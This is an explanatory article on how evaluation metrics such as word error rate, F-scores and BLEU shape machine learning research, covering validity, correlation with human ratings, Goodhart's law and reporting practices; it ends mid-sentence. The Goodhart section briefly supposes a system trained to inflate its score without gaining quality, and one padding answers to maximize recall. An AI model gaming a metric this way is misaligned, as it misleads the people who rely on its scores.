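# How evaluation metrics shape progress in machine learning

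## What an evaluation metric is and why researchers rely on one

An evaluation metric is a fixed formula or procedure that turns a computer system's outputs into a score. In machine learning, where systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, researchers usually rely on these scores to judge whether a new method is better than an old one. A quality that the metric doesn't measure therefore doesn't count in the comparison, however much users care about it.

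A metric can rank systems only in combination with other parts of an evaluation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a *task* as a particular specification of a problem, as represented in a dataset, such as translating a given set of two thousand news sentences from English into German rather than translation in general. The *test set* holds the inputs on which researchers score every system, and they keep it separate from the training data that the systems learn from. Each input often comes with a *reference*, a human-made answer that the metric compares with the system's output. A *baseline* is a simple or standard method that a new one should beat. A *leaderboard* publicly ranks systems by score, and researchers call the top system the state of the art. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses MNIST, a collection of small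 images of handwritten digits, to illustrate how a task, a dataset and a metric combine. The task is to name the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of digits that a system names correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so accuracy can barely distinguish between them.

In the most common case the metric scores each output separately and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

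Here the x's are the n test inputs, f(x) is the system's output for an input, y is the reference, and ℓ is the rule for comparing an output with its reference. For MNIST, ℓ is 1 for the right digit and 0 for a wrong one, which few people would dispute. Translations and summaries have no such obvious rule. People want them to be faithful, readable and useful, but no formula captures those qualities directly, so researchers measure a substitute, called a *proxy*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) warns that evaluators sometimes confuse the criterion (fluency, for example) with the metric that stands for it, and then can no longer ask whether the metric is suitable.

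### Speech recognition and the common task method

Early researchers in artificial intelligence had no agreed way to show progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Promises on that scale went unmet, the US government cut its funding, and officials at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had to work out whether the research they funded was advancing. In the second half of the 1980s they settled on what researchers now call the common task method, or Common Task Framework. A sponsor sets one concrete problem, gives everyone the same training data, and has every system scored by the same formula on data that the developers have not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* traces the method to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles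 Wayne at DARPA, and describes it as a response to the charge that the glamour of theory had deceived the field about actual performance. Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of the principles in his 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and he shared the data with other researchers by post.

The organisers of the first DARPA speech tests had to settle many details before a score was meaningful. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the first round, which included Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. Each team ran its system on 100 recorded sentences, but the sentences differed because BBN's system learned one speaker's voice at a time and Carnegie Mellon's was meant to work for anybody. Each team also used its own scoring software. The organisers even had to decide what counted as a word, treating SAN-DIEGO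 as one and BERING STRAIT as two. The rules forbade teams to tune their systems through repeated runs on the test sentences, but allowed repeated runs to demonstrate different grammars, algorithms and architectures. Pallett admitted that such extensive use amounted to training on the test material. By the third round, described in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988), the tests used common scoring software and a single set of 300 sentences from 12 speakers for both kinds of system.

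That software added up three kinds of mistake, and the resulting figure is the *word error rate*. A program first lines up the system's transcript with the reference at the lowest total cost in errors. It then counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

*Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* (2024) gives examples of transcription errors. Writing "rouse" for "lose" is a substitution, and dropping "it" from "has it gone missing" is a deletion. If the speaker said "they wore masks" and the transcript reads "they wore many masks", the extra word is an insertion. That last transcript has a word error rate of one third, but its percentage of words correct, which the DARPA software also reported, is 100 because all three of the speaker's words are there.

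Specialists disagreed about which of the two figures to trust. Pallett reports Hunt's criticism that the alignment with the lowest total penalty often pairs words that match only by accident, which makes the error count too low. When Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser, the alignment gave a deletion rate of 0.16% when the true rate was 26.9%, and an insertion rate of 73.2% when the true rate was 100%. The share of correct words was close to its true value (19.4% against 19.0%), so Hunt thought it the more reliable measure, although it ignores words that the system inserted. For recognisers as good as the best of 1987, the alignment underestimated insertions and deletions by less than a tenth of a percentage point each.

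Researchers disliked regular testing at first, and some compared it to being back in first grade. But once a team had the scoring program, it could run it at no cost after every change, and people who had objected to two tests a year were later testing themselves every hour. Funders could follow the scores over time. Rival schools that had argued for years could settle some of their disputes, since anyone could repeat a comparison and get the same result. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, reports the claim that the DARPA evaluations had significantly raised performance, as the chosen measures defined it, and adds that these laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions.

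### How the definition decides the rank

An example shows how much a metric's definition matters. Suppose someone asks two systems which planets of the solar system have rings. The reference answer lists Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. System A answers "Saturn and Uranus", and System B answers "Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, Mars and Venus".

*Precision* is the share of a system's answers that are right. *Recall* is the share of the right answers that the system gave.

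| | Right answers given | Answers given | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| System B | 4 | 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

A scores higher on precision and B scores higher on recall, and both scores are correct. A reader who will repeat the answer in print may prefer A, because it included nothing false. Someone listing candidates to check by telescope would prefer B.

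Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F-score, which in its usual form is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). This weights the two equally and puts B ahead of A, 0.80 to 0.67. The general formula is (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R), and setting β to one half gives precision more weight, which puts A ahead, 0.83 to 0.71. A single number produces a clean ranking only because somebody has already decided how bad a false answer is compared with a missing one. If developers know that recall will decide the ranking, they can maximize it by having their system name all eight planets every time.

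Word error rate involves the same kind of decision, because it counts every wrong word equally. The online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) describes a system with a 15% error rate whose users complete their tasks without trouble, because the errors fall on words like "uh" and "a" or later software corrects them. A second system could have a much lower error rate and still get the street name wrong in every request for directions.

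### How researchers check a metric

Psychologists have faced this problem with intelligence tests, where a score on a set of puzzles has to stand for something nobody can observe directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the psychologists' concept of *validity*. In the version they adopt, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the score itself. The most modest conclusion is that a system will do about as well on new inputs of the same kind. Three conditions are enough to support it: the test data are independent of the systems, the examples are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them.

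The early speech tests were weak on the last point because they were small. Carnegie Mellon's 100 test sentences in March 1987 contained only 836 words. Even if errors fell on words independently of one another, a recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong in the long run could easily score anywhere between 3.5% and 6.5% on a test of that size. Violating the second condition can make a score more misleading. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had an average word error rate of 12.8% across several collections of speech, but its rate was 24.65% on recordings of people who stutter in the 2024 comparison of recognisers for stuttered speech. The 12.8% average, though fair for the speech it came from, was a poor guide to how accurately Whisper would transcribe these speakers.

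Whether a metric tracks what people care about is a separate question from how far its scores carry over to new data. The standard check is to compare the metric with human ratings, and machine translation has the longest record of such checks. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects translations from competing systems and asks people to rate them. In 2019 raters scored translations on a slider from 0 to 100, and the organisers typically gathered between 1,500 and 2,500 ratings per system where they could find enough raters. The cost of collecting these ratings is the main reason researchers want automatic metrics.

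Researchers can make the comparison at two levels. For *system-level agreement*, they take each system's average human rating and its metric score, and calculate how closely the two sets of numbers move together. They mostly use Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling line. *Segment-level agreement* concerns single outputs, usually sentences. It is harder to achieve, because at system level many errors cancel out. If a metric misjudges individual sentences by 10 points in random directions, its average over a thousand sentences is off by only about 0.3 points. So a metric can be good at ranking systems and still be nearly useless for judging whether a particular translation is good. Averaging does not correct a metric that consistently scores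 one system's style too high.

High agreement at system level can also mislead. In 2019 the correlation between the leading metrics and human ratings was often above 0.9 over all the systems in the competition. When the organisers narrowed the field step by step to the four best, it fell towards zero or below in seven of the 18 language pairs. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the data in *Tangled up in BLEU* and found that one or two very bad systems had produced much of the agreement. Almost any metric can rank a very bad system last, and a single point far from all the others is enough to pull the correlation towards 1. From English to German there were 22 systems, two of them outliers. Without those two, the correlation for BLEU, the most widely used translation metric, dropped from 0.97 to 0.81. For YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the original sentence and uses no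 reference, it dropped from 0.92 to −0.01.

The effect of removing an outlier varied by language pair. For Lithuanian to English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 0.96 with the outlier and 0.97 without it. For Gujarati to English, YiSi-2 had scored the outlier wrongly, and its correlation rose from −0.57 to 0.82 without it. Mathur and colleagues also doubted that metrics are especially bad at judging good systems. Among German–English systems, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments on those ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system. Such large swings are mostly noise, and they occur in any small group of systems of similar quality, good or bad.

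A metric's scores track quality less closely when the systems being compared are similar in quality. Suppose that a score equals true quality plus an unrelated error. The correlation between score and quality is then σ_Q/√(σ_Q² + σ_E²), where σ_Q is the standard deviation of quality among the systems and σ_E is the standard deviation of the errors. If σ_Q is 3 and σ_E is 1, the correlation is 0.95. If the errors stay the same but σ_Q is only 0.5, the correlation is 0.45.

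Unfortunately, researchers do most of their comparing within this narrow field, since a new method usually competes with the best existing ones. Mathur and colleagues looked at all 1,362 pairs of systems in the 2019 data. Most published papers reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but human raters saw a real improvement in only about half of the pairs with a difference that size. Checking a result against a second metric is of limited help, because more than half of the errors made by any one of the five metrics compared were common to all five.

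### Goodhart's law

The errors described so far occur whether or not anyone tries to raise the score. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces the popular wording to Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about examination performance that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The social scientist Donald Campbell described much the same thing, arguably before Goodhart.

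*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the breakdown can happen. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever error the score contains, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. In the *causal* variant, someone intervenes to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, as when a teacher raises grades but the pupils know no more than before. The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own aims. When officials in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

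In a simple case of the regressional variant, a system's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its quality and E is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. If a system scores m, its expected quality is m/2, because quality and error have the same distribution and so account for equal shares of the score on average. When the variances σ_Q² and σ_E² differ, the expected quality is m × σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

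If twenty such systems are on a leaderboard, the top score will be about 2.64 on average, but the winner's expected quality will be only 1.32. With a hundred systems, the figures are about 3.55 and 1.77. Choosing the winner is still sensible, because its expected quality is well above the average of zero and rises as more systems are added. But the gap between its score and its expected quality also grows. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this with the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option that looks best to disappoint whoever picks it.

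Manheim and Garrabrant call this divergence unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to overcome. These claims are compatible because every imperfect metric has this gap, but anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating an estimate given evidence. In the example, the correction halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. A system that scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.0, while one that scores 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.28.

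*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant does not feel like something the original law was about, and the arithmetic supports this. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, but here the regularity holds, since expected quality is half the score at both m = 1 and m = 4.

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough compared with very high quality, an enormous score is more likely to come from one huge error than from an excellent system, and selecting harder stops helping. The paper calls Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation of the metric is useless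 for the true goal and *strong* when it does harm.

Selecting among finished systems also differs from training a system to score well. In the leaderboard example, nobody influenced the error, and the winner was partly lucky. If the luck came from the choice of test questions, a winner that scored 2.64 would be expected to score about 1.32 on a fresh test set. Now suppose that a system has a quality of 1 and has learned to produce the error, so that training on the metric has raised its error term from 0 to 3. It scores 4 and will score about 4 on any new set of similar questions, so the halving rule would estimate its quality as 2, twice the true figure. Similarly, the system that names all eight planets will have perfect recall however many new questions about planets the examiners write. They will notice the problem only if they also count the wrong answers or read its output.

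## BLEU and machine translation from 2002

Around 2000, developers who wanted to know whether a change had improved their translation system usually had to ask people to read its output. This could take weeks or months, and every new version needed new judgments. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM described a "logjam" of good research ideas waiting to be evaluated. They wanted a score that a program could compute after each day's changes. They called it the bilingual evaluation understudy, or BLEU, because it would fill in for human judges when developers needed quick or frequent evaluations.

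BLEU was modeled on word error rate, which had worked well in speech recognition. But a recording has more or less one correct transcript, while a sentence has many good translations that differ in words and word order. BLEU therefore allows several reference translations for each sentence, and it counts short runs of matching words anywhere in the sentence instead of aligning the whole sentence word by word.

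### Computing the score

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, BLEU starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference. Single-word matches mostly reflect whether the translation has the right content, and longer matches reflect whether it reads fluently.

Plain precision can give a bad translation a high score. If the output is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven words occur in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore *clips* each n-gram's count to the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

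The four precisions usually fall steeply as n grows, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words. BLEU instead uses the geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. If any precision is zero, the whole score is zero, which happens often with single sentences. The IBM team avoided this by adding up the matches over the whole test set before dividing.

Very short outputs cause another problem. The output "of the" can have perfect precision and still leave out nearly everything. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, but recall makes little sense with several references. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls the most reference words and is the worst translation. BLEU instead has a *brevity penalty* (BP), which depends on the total length of the output, c, and the total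 length of the references, r, where r counts only the reference closest in length to each output sentence:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

An output that is 10% too short has its score multiplied by about 0.89. The final score lies between 0 and 1, but researchers usually multiply it by 100, so a gain of one BLEU point is a gain of 0.01.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) used a news sentence about a prisoner named Orejuela as an example. One of the four reference translations includes "Orejuela appeared calm as he was led to the American plane". The system's output began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane," and ended "which will to Miami, Florida." The output has 18 words, counting punctuation marks.

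| Length of n-gram | Number in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

The three single words that don't count as matches are "when", "taken" and the second comma, which clipping excludes because no reference has more than one comma. The closest reference is also 18 words long, so there is no brevity penalty. The BLEU score is therefore the fourth root of 15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15, or about 0.42.

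The BLEU score depends on word order only through the matching n-grams. Seven of the 17 two-word runs in the output have no match in the reference translations. Cutting the sentence there leaves eight pieces, such as "he was" and "to the American plane", and rearranging them preserves every match. There are 8! = 40,320 arrangements, so at least that many versions score about 0.42. One of them is "to Miami, Florida. taken he was which will, when to the American plane appeared calm". The words "when" and "taken" contribute nothing to the score, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change it. Some longer sentences in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10⁷³ such arrangements.

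No working system would produce these scrambles, and Callison-Burch and colleagues presented the argument as theoretical. The number of arrangements also shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference. Still, if so many different sentences get the same score, people are unlikely to find them all equally good, and a higher score need not mean a better translation.

Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would often be wrong about single sentences. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out over a test set, and checked this on about 500 sentences from Chinese news stories. They compared five sets of English translations, three by commercial systems and two by people. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese rated translations of 50 of the sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU's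 correlation was 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings, and it correctly ordered two commercial systems of similar quality.

That result was encouraging, but the correlation was based on five data points. The two human translators scored 0.19 and 0.26, and the best machine scored 0.09. Such a large gap between humans and machines makes a high correlation easy to obtain, as the outliers did in WMT's 2019 data.

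### Tuning systems on BLEU

The IBM team designed BLEU to evaluate finished systems. Within a year it had become part of how researchers built them.

The leading systems of the time were *phrase-based* statistical systems, which learned from large collections of texts and their human translations. Such a system cut a sentence into short stretches of words, looked up possible translations of each stretch in a table that it had learned, and put the pieces together in some order. It gave every candidate translation a total score:

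total = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_k h_k

Each h measures one feature of the candidate, such as how often human translators had paired these phrases or how common the resulting word sequences are in English. The weights, w, set how much each feature counts, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest total.

*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed choosing a translation system's weights to maximize its score on the evaluation metric itself. Researchers had previously chosen weights that made good translations as probable as possible under the model. With the new method, they set aside some sentences with reference translations and searched for the weights that produced the highest BLEU score on them.

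The search needs a special method because BLEU depends only on the winning candidates. A small change in a weight usually has no effect until one candidate overtakes another and the output changes abruptly, so ordinary training methods have no slope to follow. Suppose candidate A has feature values 2 and 1, candidate B has 1 and 3, and the first weight is fixed at 1. If the second weight is w, A's total is 2 + w and B's is 1 + 3w, so B overtakes A at w = 0.5. Each sentence's output can change only at such crossing points. The program finds them all, computes BLEU in each interval between them and keeps the best w. It then varies the weights in other directions, translates the sentences again to get new candidates, and repeats the process. The method works well for a few dozen weights at most.

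BLEU suited phrase-based systems even before tuning. These systems assembled their output from short runs of words that human translators had used, and gave more weight to runs that are common in the target language. BLEU counted the short runs in the output that also appeared in a human reference translation. A *rule-based* system, which relies on dictionaries and grammar rules written by experts, can express the same meaning in words that no reference contains, and BLEU gives no credit for those words.

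*The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) measured how closely tuning fits a system to the metric used. They tuned the same Chinese–English system to different metrics and scored each version on all of them. The alternatives to BLEU included translation edit rate (TER) and METEOR. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into a reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. METEOR also accepts synonyms and gives more weight to recall.

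| Version tuned to | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |

Each of the three versions scores best on the metric used to build it. A researcher comparing the first two would see a gain of three points on BLEU but a loss of more than five on TER. Researchers now use the term *metric interference* for building and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones.

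Cer and colleagues also asked people to compare the translations, and BLEU did well. For Chinese, people preferred the BLEU-tuned version to one tuned to an improved form of TER in 57.5% of comparisons. For Arabic, they preferred the BLEU-tuned version to one tuned to a form of METEOR in 62% of comparisons. Most of the other differences were too small to be statistically significant. Earlier research had found that TER and METEOR agreed better with human judgments than BLEU did, so tuning to them should have given better translations. Och had expected this, writing that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality".

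One reason is that a metric can agree with people about existing systems and still have weaknesses that appear when systems are tuned to it. For example, Cer and colleagues expected that tuning to BLEU without its brevity penalty would produce absurdly short translations. Another reason is that a system may lack the features it needs to benefit from a better metric. TER penalizes moved phrases less than word error rate does, but these systems had little ability to move phrases, and tuning to either metric gave much the same result. Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and the closely related NIST were still the best general choices for tuning.

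### The counterexamples of 2006

By 2006, according to Callison-Burch and colleagues, conference papers routinely cited a higher BLEU score as evidence of better translation without showing any translated sentences. The three researchers argued that a higher score was neither necessary nor sufficient for better translation. Their evidence that it was not sufficient came from the rearranged sentences, and their evidence that it was not necessary came from two cases in which BLEU underrated real output.

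In the 2005 evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for *adequacy*, the amount of the reference's meaning that the translation conveyed. The Arabic–English entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Across the seven entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted, the squared correlation (R²) between BLEU and adequacy was 0.14, but it rose to 0.87 when the entry that people ranked first was excluded. For fluency, excluding that entry raised R² from 0.002 to 0.74.

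A sentence about Iran shows how a worse translation can share more words with the reference. According to the reference, Iran had announced that its foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The entry that people liked best used "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling", and the judges gave it fives and fours. The entry that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and garbled the accusation, and the judges gave it threes and twos. It still matched 27 single words, against 24 for the better translation, and the same number of three-word runs.

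The top entry was not fully automatic. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. Callison-Burch had written the entry's system description. The other six entries were all phrase-based systems trained on the same parallel texts, and most of them had tuned their weights on BLEU. Human editing made the top entry's translations better, but the BLEU score did not reflect the improvement. One can fairly object that a machine translation metric need not be right about text that people have edited, but the IBM team had wanted BLEU to stay valid as machines approached human quality, and had offered its high scores for human translators as evidence that it would.

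In the other case, which involved no human help, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial rule-based system, with two phrase-based systems on French–English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained one phrase-based system on 14 to 15 million words per language and the other on 1/64 of that material. They chose the second because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system. Judging by these ratings, BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality.

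The Systran comparison is the stronger counterexample, although the test favoured the statistical systems. They had been trained on the same parliamentary proceedings that supplied the test sentences, and had picked up the institution's set phrases. Some of Systran's disadvantage may therefore have come from the choice of texts rather than its method. In either case, anyone who ranked the systems by BLEU would have underrated Systran.

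Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU appropriate for tracking broad, incremental changes to one system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning weights until somebody found a better metric. They considered it inappropriate for comparing systems that work in radically different ways, detecting improvements in aspects of translation that BLEU models badly, and monitoring improvements that affect only a few sentences in the test set.

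That advice also applied to past attempts to improve statistical systems. Some researchers had added *syntax*, the grammatical structure of sentences. Others had added *word sense disambiguation*, which works out whether "bank", for instance, means a riverside or a business. Several of these attempts had not raised BLEU, but Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that some might deserve a second look, with people checking the specific feature that the method was supposed to improve. A system that gets one more ambiguous word right in every ten sentences changes very few n-grams, but it may prevent a serious misunderstanding.

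They did not carry out such a re-evaluation, so the suggestion remained a hypothesis. Research on syntax also continued, and in 2010 Cer and colleagues still thought that a syntactic system might make better use of metrics like TER. But the case shows how a metric could affect the choice of methods without anyone deciding against one. When a researcher tries an idea and the score stays flat, the idea looks like a failure.

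### How well BLEU agrees with people

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter treated BLEU the way medical researchers treat a substitute for the outcome they care about. They sometimes judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer, but they accept such a substitute only if studies have shown that it predicts the outcome. Using thresholds borrowed from medicine, the review classed correlations of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low.

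BLEU's correlations with human evaluations were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems, but poor for individual texts and for systems that generate text for purposes other than translation. Reiter concluded that BLEU is suitable for its original purpose of helping developers weed out bad ideas quickly, but that it should not be the main evidence in a paper claiming that one method is better than another.

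Part of the reason was how much the results varied. The correlations that WMT's organisers had reported each year from 2007 to 2016 for German-to-English news translation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, they ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013, then fell to 0.22 the following year. Only six of the 20 figures reach Reiter's medium threshold. The correlations varied this much even though the language pair and type of text stayed the same, so a researcher with a new set of systems could hardly predict how far to trust the BLEU score.

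The human evaluations were weak too. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative. None measured the effect on real users. Reiter also could not determine whether BLEU favours some technologies, as Callison-Burch and colleagues had argued, because too many papers did not identify the technologies they had compared.

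### Different scores under one name

Published BLEU scores were not always comparable. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) pointed out that the name covers a family of calculations with different settings, such as the number of reference translations. The same English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, because a second reference gives the output more n-grams to match.

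*Tokenization*, the rule for dividing text into words, is a less visible setting. If a program splits "rich-text" into "rich" and "text" in both the output and the reference, it changes the n-grams it counts. Post scored one system's output for 12 translation directions using common ways of preparing the text. The scores differed by about one point on average, and by 1.8 points from German to English. Ignoring capitalization could add another point. Many papers reported gains smaller than these differences.

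Post then tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, and could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The test set could also differ. The English–German set from WMT's 2014 competition exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, which many researchers did not know.

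Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the references itself, so users cannot alter them, and applies one standard tokenization. It also prints every setting in a line of text that researchers can include in their papers. Researchers in sentence parsing had long avoided the problem by sharing one scoring program, much as the DARPA speech tests had done from their third round.

### The survey of 769 papers

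*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, all of which compared the quality of at least two translation systems. BLEU was reported in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% relied on it alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020, that share was 82.1%.

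Marie and colleagues counted at least 108 new metrics proposed over the decade, many of which agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. Of these, 89% were never used in a translation paper at these conferences, apart from the papers that proposed them. Only two appeared in more than two papers. One was chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words and so does not depend on how a program splits the text.

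Marie and colleagues thought researchers kept using BLEU so they could compare their results with earlier work, and because they felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Reviewers also pressured researchers to use it. In 2017, one was suspicious of a conference submission because it reported METEOR but not BLEU.

The comparisons were often less reliable than they looked. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier papers instead of running the older systems again, and not all of these used SacreBLEU. Statistical significance tests, which check whether a difference could be due to chance, appeared in 65% of papers in 2011 but became much rarer after 2016. In the last two years of the survey, 38 papers (17.4%) had all the faults it recorded: they relied only on BLEU, copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor significance tests, and compared systems that had used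 different data.

Marie and colleagues used entries from WMT's 2020 competition to show how comparing BLEU scores can mislead. In Japanese-to-English translation, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU, and one from Tohoku University and its partners scored 25.5. Most papers would have treated a 1.1-point lead as clear evidence of a better system. But chrF put the Tohoku system very slightly ahead, and human judges ranked it first. A different tokenization, with standardised punctuation, raised the Tohoku score to 27.8 without any change to the translation. If another team had copied NiuTrans's 26.6 and compared it with that 27.8, the Tohoku system would have come out ahead only because the scores were computed differently.

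They also replaced one sentence of the Tohoku output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the repetitions added thousands of unmatched n-grams to the totals. A statistical test still found no significant difference between the two versions. The test draws many new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and more than a third of them leave out the altered sentence. The size of a BLEU difference is therefore a poor guide to its reliability, although most papers judged reliability by size.

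### The case for BLEU

Post called BLEU a boon to the field, though it has many weaknesses. It was fast, cheap and usable for almost any language, and researchers had used it, together with larger human evaluations, to guide their work through a decade and a half of improving translation quality. In 2018 the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave Papineni and colleagues its Test-of-Time award. Even Marie and colleagues accepted that BLEU is a valid metric when researchers use it properly.

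Translation improved while BLEU was the dominant metric, but nobody can rerun those years with a different one, so the improvement alone doesn't show that BLEU was the best choice. BLEU is easier to defend on speed, because a developer who tests ten changes a week cannot organise ten human evaluations. Most of those tests compare two versions of the same system, a use of BLEU that Reiter approved, as did Callison-Burch and colleagues.

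The arrival of neural translation also counts in BLEU's favour. Neural networks replaced phrase-based systems from the mid-2010s, although BLEU had come into use alongside the older method and Reiter worried that it might be unfair to the new one. The neural papers reported their progress in BLEU, and the gains were large enough to show despite any such bias. A moderately biased metric may delay or hide small improvements from an unfamiliar method but still register a large one. The expected gains from the work on word senses were small, so such a bias could have hidden them.

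### BLEU in 2025 and 2026

BLEU is still the most common metric in translation research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025, and had people check samples of the results. Among papers devoted to translation alone, 87.4% reported BLEU. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, has been the second most common metric every year since 2022. Only 26% of translation papers included a human evaluation.

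A manual count gives a similar figure for 2025. *Pearmut* (2026) lists 108 papers from three major conferences that year with "translation" or "MT" in their titles. Of these, 24% had a human evaluation, 51% lacked one, and 25% did not need one.

Yang and colleagues call the persistence of BLEU and similar metrics *metric inertia*. They attribute it partly to older datasets, which typically have only one reference per input and so make counting matching words an easy choice. Counting matching words becomes a bigger problem as systems improve, because modern language models produce many good translations that share few phrases with the reference. They recommend adding metrics that compare meaning and treating BLEU as a secondary baseline.

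BLEU now often appears beside other metrics, and some researchers keep it mainly for continuity with earlier work. A doctoral thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), explains that virtually all translation papers used BLEU as their primary metric until recently, which left a valuable historical record. The thesis reports SacreBLEU scores so that others can compare them.

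Developers also still use BLEU in training. *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents a program that computes the score for each sentence on a graphics processor while a model is learning. It is not meant to replace SacreBLEU for published scores. Scoring each sentence is convenient for training, but BLEU scores match human judgments least well on single sentences.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, offer a more modest role for automatic metrics. Suppose that people have rated two systems on 100 sentences, and a metric has scored both systems on those sentences and on 800 more. The researchers start with the average difference in the human ratings and correct it with the metric:

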